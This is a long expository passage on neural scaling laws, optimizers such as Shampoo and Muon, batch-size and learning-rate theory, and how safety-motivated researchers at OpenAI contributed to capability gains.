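Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed OpenAI's results. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and OpenAI's team had used one long schedule for all its models. A short run therefore stopped while its learning rate was still high, which made its results worse than they would have been with a shorter schedule.

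Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, using models of up to 901 million weights. They reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. These are the exponents for the number of weights on one of their two text collections:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| The 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
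| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's team had measured 0.88 and then lowered it with a correction for batch size.

The largest change came from correcting how model size and compute were counted. OpenAI's researchers had left the embeddings out of the model's size, partly because this produced cleaner trends. They also left out the compute of the final layer, which turns the network's values into a probability for each token. One of their small Transformers had two layers and a width of 128, or about 0.4 million weights by their count. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its final layer needs another 6.4 million, so they missed 94% of the compute. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the same omission is about 0.4%. Because the error shrank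 as models grew, it made small models look much more efficient than they were.

The second problem was the warmup, which lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The best run for many small models would have been shorter than that, but they needed extra text to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly as the training budget increased, and the best model size seem to grow quickly. The batch size caused a similar problem, since batches of half a million tokens left the small models with only a few hundred training steps.

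DeepMind's explanation turned out to account for little of the discrepancy. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last setup reached 0.50 without any decay. Versions of the explanation still appear, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to OpenAI's team extrapolating from the early part of training.

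Pearce and Song reached part of the same diagnosis almost entirely by calculation. They assumed that DeepMind's formula was right and worked out what OpenAI's team would then have measured. In a typical Transformer, depth grows with width, so the weights OpenAI counted grow with the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only with the width itself. From DeepMind's list of models they estimated

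total weights = counted weights + 47,491 × (counted weights)^(1/3)

Embeddings make up half of all weights in a model with 10 million non-embedding weights, but only 1% in a model with 10 billion. Pearce and Song put this relation into the loss formula and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study. The result was not an exact power law, but the best-fitting power law had an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then checked this by training five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

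Pearce and Song's analysis is a good example of mathematics explaining an experimental result, but DeepMind's measurements had corrected the rule two years earlier, and the analysis had to start from them. Someone could have noticed the missing final layer in 2020, since OpenAI described its counting method in the paper. Working out how much the omission distorted the exponent would have been much harder without a better law for comparison.

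DeepMind's fit also contained errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI's re-analysis, reconstructed part of the data and found that the third method's margins of error were implausibly narrow. For Gopher's compute, this method's original constants give a best size of about 40 billion weights, while the corrected ones give about 72 billion, very close to the size DeepMind chose. The main conclusion still seems robust, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds even with sizeable errors in the counts of weights.

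### The gain from dividing budgets better

Scaling laws could have sped up AI development by helping developers divide a training budget, by letting them forecast the results of a planned run, or by leading them to spend more. The first effect is the easiest to measure.

In a reconstruction of past efficiency gains, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's gave a 3.7-fold gain for a notable model of 2023. The gain depends on scale, because the two rules gave similar results at the model sizes OpenAI tested but diverged as budgets grew. At the rates used earlier (3-fold yearly progress in software and 5-fold growth in compute), a 3.7-fold gain equals about six months of combined progress, or about 14 months of software progress alone. The 14-month figure falls within the 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI attributed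 to the new rule in 2024.

The two estimates are not independent, because both calculate what a developer would lose by following the wrong formula. Gundlach and colleagues warn that they don't know which rule most developers followed, so their figure isn't evidence of cause and effect.

Scaling laws also shouldn't get credit for the whole gain, because much of it came from correcting mistakes caused by an earlier scaling law. Some developers were already using plenty of text before 2020. Google's T5 model from 2019 had 11 billion weights and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 90 per weight. T5 has a different design from GPT-3, and one model is weak evidence, but developers without any formula might have divided their budgets better between 2020 and 2022 than those who followed Kaplan's. Together, the two papers may have improved the division of budgets by much less than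 3.7-fold.

### Forecasting the loss of a planned run

OpenAI's GPT-4 report from 2023 describes the best-known forecast. The company fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × C^b + c

to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, it used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, and the prediction was accurate. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But the report acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict.

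On a much smaller scale, Porian and colleagues fitted a curve to runs of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, then trained one model with about three times as much compute. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. The extrapolation worked only when they tuned the optimizer for each model size.

A forecast can make research faster, even though it doesn't improve a training method. A team can compare two designs by training small models and extending both curves, instead of training both at full size. It can also spot a problem when results are worse than forecast. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) describe such a case at the Chinese company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. When the losses of their larger language models rose above the expected line, they searched for better settings, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. Such savings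 are hard to measure because developers rarely report the large runs that a forecast let them skip.

The forecasts are also limited because they predict loss, and a small improvement in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do, or with no change that users notice. Porian and colleagues point out that many abilities don't appear in models as small as theirs.

### Confidence to invest

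Scaling laws may have had their largest effect on spending. Kaplan and colleagues ended their summary by saying they expected that "larger language models will perform better". Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. Several people worked on both papers, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper. A smooth curve over many orders of magnitude is a good argument for a large budget, because a company can use it to estimate what the money will buy. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) counts scaling laws among the main observations behind the success of today's language models.

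By the same conversion as before, doubling its training budget moves a company ahead by about three months, and spending ten times as much moves it ahead by about ten months. (The 17 months given earlier for a tenfold budget measured compute growth alone.) So if the 2020 paper persuaded OpenAI to train a model even four times as large as it otherwise would have, that mattered as much as the entire 2022 correction.

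But we can't tell how much of the spending the paper caused. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the paper appeared, although OpenAI may already have had early results to show. GPT-2 was also clearly better than its smaller predecessor, which was a reason to build a larger model even without a formula. After ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, companies could justify their budgets by pointing to customers and competitors. The curves probably mattered most between 2019 and 2022, when few people outside a handful of companies expected much from larger language models.

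### What would have happened without the papers

Someone would probably have found the basic regularity soon without OpenAI's paper. Hestness and colleagues had already published power laws for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in December 2017, more than two years earlier. Their experiments used about 50 years of GPU time. They also proposed using the curves to work out how much compute a company would need to reach a given accuracy. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) credits them with the first study of predictable scaling in neural networks.

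The formula was also available early. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a law that expresses a network's error as the sum of a power of the model's size, a power of the amount of data and a constant. DeepMind used the same form in 2022.

Neither paper had much visible effect on the size of the largest models. Baidu's experiments mostly used LSTMs, and its researchers asked which model best fits a given amount of data, not how to divide a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's paper answered the second question for Transformers, and OpenAI was ready to act on the answer. The paper therefore brought the observation forward by almost no time, but it could have brought forward the decision to train GPT-3 by a year or more.

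The lead time for Chinchilla's correction is harder to judge. Kaplan's rule stood for 26 months even though companies were spending millions of dollars on models that were too large for their training data, which suggests the mistake was hard to see. But checking the rule took little compute. One of the scaling experiments by Porian and colleagues took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of Gopher's training run. They knew which answer to look for, but any large developer could have run many such experiments. A lead time of several months to two years seems plausible.

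### Theories of the exponents

Theorists had expected power laws for decades. Hestness and colleagues cite calculations from the early 1990s in which a learning system's error falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Baidu's experiments also found power laws, but with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent for word-based language models was only 0.066. Halving the error takes 4 times the data with an exponent of 0.5 but tens of thousands of times as much with 0.066, so a developer who relied on the theory would have greatly underestimated the data needed.

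Attempts to explain the measured exponents came after the fits. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, describes the theoretical interest as following its empirical findings. In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's study, proposed an explanation based on the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs fill a space with d dimensions and a network with N weights divides it into about N regions. Each region then has a width of about N^(−1/d). If the network draws a straight line through each region, its error grows with the square of the width and its squared error with the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as

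N^(−4/d)

To match OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for model size, d would have to be about 53. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) developed this idea into a broader theory that distinguishes several kinds of scaling. But estimating the dimension of natural language is difficult, so developers can't use the formula in place of a fit.

Other theorists derived the division of the budget in two 2024 papers cited by Porian and colleagues. The papers obtained Chinchilla's exponent of 0.5 in simplified settings, one for linear regression on random features and the other for data produced by a two-layer network of infinite width. Both derivations agree with the experiments, but developers had already been using the exponent for two years.

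The most direct attempt so far is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026). They start from two properties of a text collection. First, the correlation between words falls with the distance n between them as n^(−β), where β is unrelated to the β in DeepMind's formula. Second, knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls with the length n of that text as n^(−γ).

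A model can use a correlation only if its training data are large enough to distinguish it from chance. For P tokens, the random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. The model can therefore look back as far as the distance at which n^(−β) equals 1/√P, which is

n = P^(1 / 2β)

Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives an avoidable loss that falls as P^(−γ / 2β). For example, if β = 1, a correlation at twice the distance is half as strong, so the model needs four times the data to detect it. If γ is also 0.3, the avoidable loss falls as P^(−0.15), and ten times the data removes about 29% of it.

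The formula has no adjustable constants. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, and on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes matched those of the loss curves for small GPT-2 and Llama-style models well, especially when the models were given longer stretches of text.

This goes well beyond explaining the shape of a curve, but it has limits. The theory covers only the effect of data, not model size or compute. It assumes that the model quickly learns everything within the distance it can use, which is not true of shallow networks. γ is also hard to measure directly, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of models they had already trained. A developer therefore still needs some training runs before using the formula to make predictions.

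In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings, though they cited this work as progress. Later papers have not settled the question. *Neural Scaling Universality*, from June 2026, proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that the choice of data or design changes only the constants in front. The exponents should then be 1/3 (0.333) for the fall in loss with model size and 1/6 (0.167) for the fall with compute. DeepMind's data, with the corrected constants, give 0.348 and 0.178, which is fairly close. But in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues the exponent depends on the text, and γ was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, so the two accounts can't both be right in general. *Neural Scaling Universality* presents its proposal as a hypothesis that still needs full verification.

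In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (October 2026) still described first-principles explanations as limited, even in simple settings. They solved a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. Their predictions closely matched experiments on real text, but the model is far simpler than a frontier model.

### How developers use scaling fits now

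Researchers still refit the curves and now use them for more than choosing a model's size. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares new designs by tuning each one separately and then fitting a separate law to it. Some changes, such as enlarging the model during training, improved the exponent, so their advantage over an ordinary Transformer grew with compute. If this holds at larger scale, it is evidence against fixed exponents.

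The formula is still changing. In DeepMind's version, the penalties for a small model and for little text add up, whereas in one of OpenAI's they interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two ideas. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula's error in extrapolating to bigger models was about two-thirds lower than DeepMind's, but it was only slightly better for the most distant predictions. The comparison is based on how well the formulas fit the data, not on a derivation from how networks learn.

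Large developers also fit scaling laws to their own data. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report describes using small training runs to estimate the best model for its compute budget, which was one with 402 billion weights trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 39 tokens per weight, roughly twice Chinchilla's ratio.

Developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, on about 11 trillion tokens, or more than 3,600 per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per weight is best only for lowering the training loss on a fixed training budget. A company also has to pay to run the model afterwards, which takes about two operations per weight for every token.

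The corrected formula can show when training a smaller model on more data saves compute overall. A model with 35 billion weights would match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it saw about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each token it later processes would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total. In May 2025, Google said its products and services were processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, so a popular model can pass this point quickly. Chinchilla's ratio is therefore much less important as a target, but the formula behind it is still useful for calculating how much extra training a smaller model needs.

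Reinforcement learning needs a different curve. Developers usually measure it by the share of problems a model solves, which can't rise above 100%, so a simple power law eventually fails. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities used an S-shaped curve instead:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

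M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible progress, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 hours of chip time. With B = 1, it scores 40% at that point, 50% after 30,000 hours and 56% after 90,000.

The researchers used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare training methods, and fitted a curve to the early part of a 100,000-hour run to predict the rest. They found that some choices mainly affect how quickly a model approaches its performance limit, while others change the limit itself, so a method that leads in a short trial can fall behind in a longer one. They chose the curve because it fitted the results well and gave stable predictions, and they tested it mainly on new problems of the same kind as those used in training. It doesn't predict how much a model trained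 on mathematics will improve at anything else.

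## Optimizers, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules

After developers use a scaling law to set a model's size and the amount of training text, they still have to choose an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), a batch size, and a schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate. Theorists have worked on all three, and Simon and colleagues count "theoretically motivated optimizers" among theory's practical contributions so far.

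### From Shampoo to Muon

Adam and AdamW adjust each weight separately, even though the weights between two layers form a matrix and their gradients are related. Full-matrix Adagrad, an older method, accounts for these relationships by tracking how each weight's gradient varies with every other's. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this requires a table with about 280 trillion entries.

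In 2018, Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced Shampoo, which replaces this table with two small ones, L for the rows of the gradient matrix G and R for its columns. Together they have about 34 million entries. L is a running sum of G × Gᵀ and R of Gᵀ × G, where Gᵀ is G with rows and columns swapped. The change to the weights is

−η × L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

The Shampoo paper derived the optimizer's update rule and proved that it converges on convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, so Shampoo clearly came from theory. However, its tables take up a lot of memory, and their matrix roots take a lot of computation to find.

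Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out in 2024 that Shampoo's rule becomes much simpler if it uses only the current gradient. The gradient, like any matrix, can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches a vector along each direction. The two roots in Shampoo's formula then cancel S and leave U × Vᵀ. If a gradient has singular values of 3 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights 30 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while the simplified rule moves them equally far in both.

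Later that year, Keller Jordan and several collaborators built Muon on the same update. Muon first keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum. It divides this matrix by its overall size, so that no singular value is above 1, and calls the result X. It then replaces X five times with

3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This formula leaves U and V unchanged and changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five rounds, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The rounds bring the singular values close to 1 without the slow calculation of U, S and V. Jordan found that errors of up to about 30% did no harm, so he chose coefficients that raise small values quickly. Finally, Muon multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. The extra arithmetic is usually less than 1% of training compute.

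### Steepest descent under the spectral norm

Bernstein and Newhouse justified this update geometrically, as steepest descent with size measured by the spectral norm. Steepest descent chooses, among all updates of a given size, the one that lowers the loss most, so the result depends on how we measure size. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the squares of all the entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector, which equals its largest singular value. Limiting the spectral norm of an update limits how much a layer's output can change for any input. One derivation of μP, which Bernstein co-wrote, uses the same idea.

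For a small update −D, the loss falls by approximately

s₁ × (u₁ᵀ D v₁) + s₂ × (u₂ᵀ D v₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of the gradient, and the u's and v's are the matching directions. If D stretches no vector by more than η, none of the brackets can exceed η. Choosing D = η × U × Vᵀ makes all of them equal to η, so no other update within the limit does better. With singular values of 3 and 0.1, the loss falls by 3.1 × η. An update proportional to the gradient, with the same limit, achieves 3.003 × η. The difference is tiny here, but it can be large in a matrix with thousands of small singular values.

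### Derivation and speed contests

Bernstein and Newhouse say in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2025) that Muon used their methods. Jordan agrees that they recommended this way of approximating U × Vᵀ, and Bernstein had been writing about steepest descent under the spectral norm for months before Muon appeared.

But the idea had been around for years without much effect. David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients in 2015, using a slower calculation and no momentum. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized each gradient before adding it to the momentum, but their method performed worse than well-tuned gradient descent. Jordan orthogonalized the momentum instead, which worked better.

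He tested Muon in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In October 2024, Muon improved the training speed by 35%, and the next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used it. The contest gives better evidence than most papers on optimizers, because anyone who could match Muon by tuning AdamW could have taken the record.

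Experiments also showed that Muon works best when AdamW trains the embeddings and the output layer. Bernstein's theory gives a reason to treat the embeddings differently, but gives none for the output layer. PyTorch, the standard software library for deep learning, now includes Muon. It uses Jordan's learning-rate scaling by default and offers the scaling that Bernstein derived as an option.

So Muon's central step came from theory, and experiments turned it into a useful method. But the theory may not correctly explain why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a deliberately absurd optimizer called Kaon, which replaces the singular values with random numbers, whereas Muon sets them all to 1. Kaon is not steepest descent under any of the usual matrix norms, yet it closely matched Muon on small GPT-2-style models. Removing only the largest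 5% of the singular values improved on plain gradient descent but did not match Muon. Muon seems to work because it stops a few strong directions from dominating the update, and many other sets of singular values do this too. If the result holds for large models, Muon resembles batch normalization, where a doubtful explanation also led to a good method. However, the mathematics behind Muon supplied the actual formula, which the hunch behind batch normalization did not.

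Other theorists have analysed Muon since its success. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon with weight decay limits the spectral norm of the weights. In the simplest version, each update has a spectral norm of η and weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction η × λ, so the two balance at a norm of 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no layer ends up stretching a vector more than tenfold. This analysis explains existing practice, since developers were already using both techniques.

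### How much Muon saves

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported in early 2025 that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that many such claims came from poorly tuned baselines. Their paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), showed that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

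They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, and calculated how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best optimizers, including Muon and SOAP (a descendant of Shampoo), all treated weights as matrices. To match them, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much text for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. An extrapolation put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. At the growth rates used earlier, a twofold gain is worth about three months of progress and a 1.1-fold gain about 13 days.

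Later results from larger models do not support that extrapolation. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, compared the optimizers at Nvidia on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at both 30 billion and 72 billion weights. The effect on benchmarks was mixed:

| Average score (%) | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon with doubled batch |
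|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Programming | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's so that both could use the same learning rate, rather than tuning each optimizer separately. Wen and colleagues warn that sharing settings can make a comparison unfair, though here it may have put Muon at a disadvantage. Khona and colleagues also give no overall speed-up to compare with the figures of 2 and 1.1.

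Most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models now train with Muon, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra still used AdamW. *Kimi K2* (Bai et al., 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion weights that Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Moonshot combined Muon with a safeguard called QK-clip because Muon alone had been unstable. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also reports no such jumps for a model with 400 billion weights trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens. These are all open models, so they don't show which optimizer the most capable closed models use.

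Developers still find it hard to predict what Muon will do in a new design. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few small networks called experts. Experts that receive more tokens train on more data, which tends to make the router send them even more. Hernanz expected Muon to weaken this effect, because an expert's update has the same size however many tokens it receives. In his experiments on small models, Muon instead roughly doubled the correction needed to keep the first mixture-of-experts layer balanced. The reports on large models differ on whether Muon should train the router, and none includes data comparing the options.

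### The gradient noise scale

Muon also works well with very large batches. Developers want large batches because many chips can process a batch in parallel, but training steps must run one after another. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens take about 350,000 steps at its largest batch size of 94.4 million tokens. With GPT-3's batch size of 3.2 million, they would take more than 10 million steps.

Beyond some point, though, a larger batch hardly improves the gradient. In 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and interested partly in how fast AI could advance, proposed a way to estimate that point. In its simplest form, their gradient noise scale is

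b = total variance of the gradient across examples / squared length of the average gradient

The rent network had gradients of −16 and −2 for its two flats. Their average is −9 and their variance is 49, so b = 49/81, or about 0.6. Both gradients point in the same direction, and one example is enough for a good step. When w reaches 2.6, the gradients are −3.2 and 1.2, with an average of −1 and a variance of 4.84, so b is about 4.8. The gradients vary more relative to their average as the network improves, so larger batches become useful later in training.

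With a batch of B examples, the variance of the average gradient falls to 1/B of its original value. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the best possible step then makes 1/(1 + b/B) as much progress as a step without noise. If training without noise would take Smin steps, training with noise takes

S = Smin × (1 + b/B)

The number of examples processed is E = S × B. This works out at Emin × (1 + B/b), where Emin = b × Smin is the smallest number that could be enough. Multiplying the two increases gives the trade-off:

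(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

Suppose a language model has a noise scale of 1 million tokens and needs at least 10,000 steps and 10 billion tokens:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

The middle row shows the critical batch size, where steps and tokens are both twice their minimum and (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1. Compared with this size, a smaller batch saves at most half of the compute but takes many more steps, and a larger one saves at most half of the steps but wastes compute.

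McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale roughly predicted the largest useful batch for image recognition, language modelling and video games. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reports measuring it during training to guide the choice of batch size, which rose from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest. The theory therefore guided a decision about one of the most capable models of its time. It probably had only a short lead over experiment, since Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google measured the same diminishing returns from larger batches in late 2018 by training networks at many batch sizes. The theory added a quantity that developers could measure during a single run.

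The formula is limited because the noise scale describes the gradients, while the useful batch size also depends on the optimizer. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon stays efficient well beyond the usual critical batch size. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW's results got worse at very large batches, while Muon and SOAP still trained well with up to 100 million tokens per batch. The useful batch size also depends on the model's design. If a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 25 million tokens gives each expert only about 0.8 million on average, so the experts can still benefit from a larger batch when the shared parts of the network no longer do.

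### The linear scaling rule

Developers who change the batch size usually have to change the learning rate too. In 2014, Alex Krizhevsky noted that in theory one should multiply the learning rate by √k when the batch size grows k-fold. In his experiments, multiplying it by k worked better, and he wrote that he could not explain why. In 2017, Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook used this linear scaling rule, with a warmup, to train an image network on ImageNet in one hour with batches of 8,192 images.

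Theorists explained the rule by treating training as a stochastic differential equation, which describes smooth motion with random jolts. Suppose we replace k small steps with one step on a batch k times as large. The small steps together move the weights by about k × η times the gradient, so the large step needs a learning rate of k × η to match. The random movement then has the same variance in both cases, k × η² × σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the gradient for one example. The older argument was wrong to keep the noise constant per step rather than per example.

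For plain gradient descent, the equation explained a rule that was already in use, but it also led to new advice. Because the equation depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, Samuel Smith and colleagues proposed in 2017 enlarging the batch during training instead of lowering the learning rate. Their networks reached about the same accuracy in fewer steps. In 2022, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues derived a different rule for Adam. When noise dominates, a batch k times as large makes the gradients about √k times smaller. Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, which already enlarges the step by √k, so the learning rate needs to grow by only √k to make the step k times as large. The square-root rule that failed for Krizhevsky is therefore right for Adam, within limits.

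Khona and colleagues used the square-root rule for AdamW and Muon while increasing the batch from 2 million tokens to up to 75 million. They justified it with the older argument about noise per step, and preferred it to the linear rule partly because it is safer for large changes. Theory guided this setting in a large training run, but they could also have found it with a few short trials.

### Learning-rate schedules

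After the warmup, developers can lower the learning rate in different ways. GPT-3 and Chinchilla used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly over the whole run. Many newer models use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the rate constant for most of training. The rate falls only near the end, during the cooldown, and the loss then drops sharply.

A loss with a sharp point shows why the cooldown helps. If the loss is the distance of w from zero, its slope is 1 or −1 however close w gets to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step therefore moves w by 0.1, and w might jump between 0.04 and −0.06 forever. It can settle only if the learning rate falls.

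Convex optimization theory limits how far the final loss can be above its minimum. If the weights start at a distance D from the best ones and the gradient is never longer than G, the gap after T steps is at most a multiple of D × G / √T. For 100,000 steps at the best constant learning rate, the multiple is about 3.6. Lowering the rate over the last fifth of training reduces it to about 2.2, because this cooldown removes a term that grows with the logarithm of T.

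*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training* (Schaipp et al., 2025) compared a bound from convex optimization theory with the loss in real training runs. The two curves had very similar shapes for both cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, including the sudden drop during the cooldown. There had been little reason to expect the theory to apply to language models, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

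They then used the theory to choose learning rates for Llama-style models with 124 million and 210 million weights. When they extended a finished run, the theory gave a lower rate for the extra steps. They also used it to adapt the best rate for one schedule to another. Both uses noticeably improved the final loss. In the theory, the best learning rate falls as 1/√T, where T is the length of the run, so a run twice as long needs a rate about 30% lower. Step Law, the formula fitted to thousands of training runs, instead gives a higher rate when there is more text. But it also gives a larger batch, which favours a higher rate, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

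Theory has mostly explained learning-rate schedules, though it has guided some choices in small experiments. Developers had adopted both schedules before Schaipp and colleagues showed why they work. The possible efficiency gain also seems small, since Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences between common schedules on small models. The main attraction of the warmup-stable-decay schedule is that a team can get results for several training lengths by starting cooldowns from different points of one long run, instead of starting a new run for each length. The shape of the cooldown came from experiments. Alexander Hägele and colleagues found in 2024 that a curve based on a square root slightly outperformed a straight line, and Nvidia used that curve in its comparison of Muon and AdamW.

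## Capability gains from safety-motivated research

Some of the researchers who developed the scaling laws and the gradient noise scale also worked on AI safety, and have since said safety was one of their reasons for studying how training scales. Their work is the best-documented case in which people worried about AI helped make it more capable. Researchers and critics have discussed a few other cases, most of which involved experiments or engineering rather than theory. In some of them, the researchers intended the gain in capability.

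### Scaling research at OpenAI

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei wrote the 2018 study of batch sizes and, with seven others, the 2020 scaling-law paper. All three later co-founded Anthropic, as did Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2020 paper.

At the time, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei gave mostly practical reasons for their work. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), they wrote that they wanted to understand how learning scales with compute and data, and that knowing the right batch size in advance would help developers train new models. The abstract of the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues covers how to divide a compute budget and does not mention safety.

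The three authors discussed the consequences more openly in an OpenAI blog post, *How AI training scales* (2018). They wrote that the ability to use large batches affects how fast AI capabilities can progress, and that their results pointed to continued fast growth in training compute. They concluded that safety research was urgent and that policymakers could use such measurements to predict what future systems would be like. So they knew when they published the work that it bore on the speed of AI progress.

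Later accounts give safety a larger role. In a March 2022 talk, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Amodei described the group's bet at OpenAI as "scaling plus safety". He told Fortune (2023) that the group had believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them the right values. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, one recalls that the scaling work took place within OpenAI's safety team, which thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously. Another says the whole reason for scaling up language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method the group wanted to use for alignment.

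The speakers now run a company that sells large models, so they have an interest in remembering their motives this way. But the 2018 post already mentions forecasting and safety. Paul Christiano, who led early work on human feedback at OpenAI, also recalls that a 2017 prototype using LSTM language models did not look promising enough to scale up.

The path from the scaling laws to a trained model is unusually clear. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the scaling laws were part of the justification for GPT-3, and the same team led the effort to train it. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to a roughly 250-fold increase in compute. The team intended this capability gain, partly for safety reasons, because a model that could read and write would be easier to use in experiments on human values. The forecasting motive could also lead to capability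 gains, since a forecast that convinces people AI will soon be powerful gives them a reason to build it.

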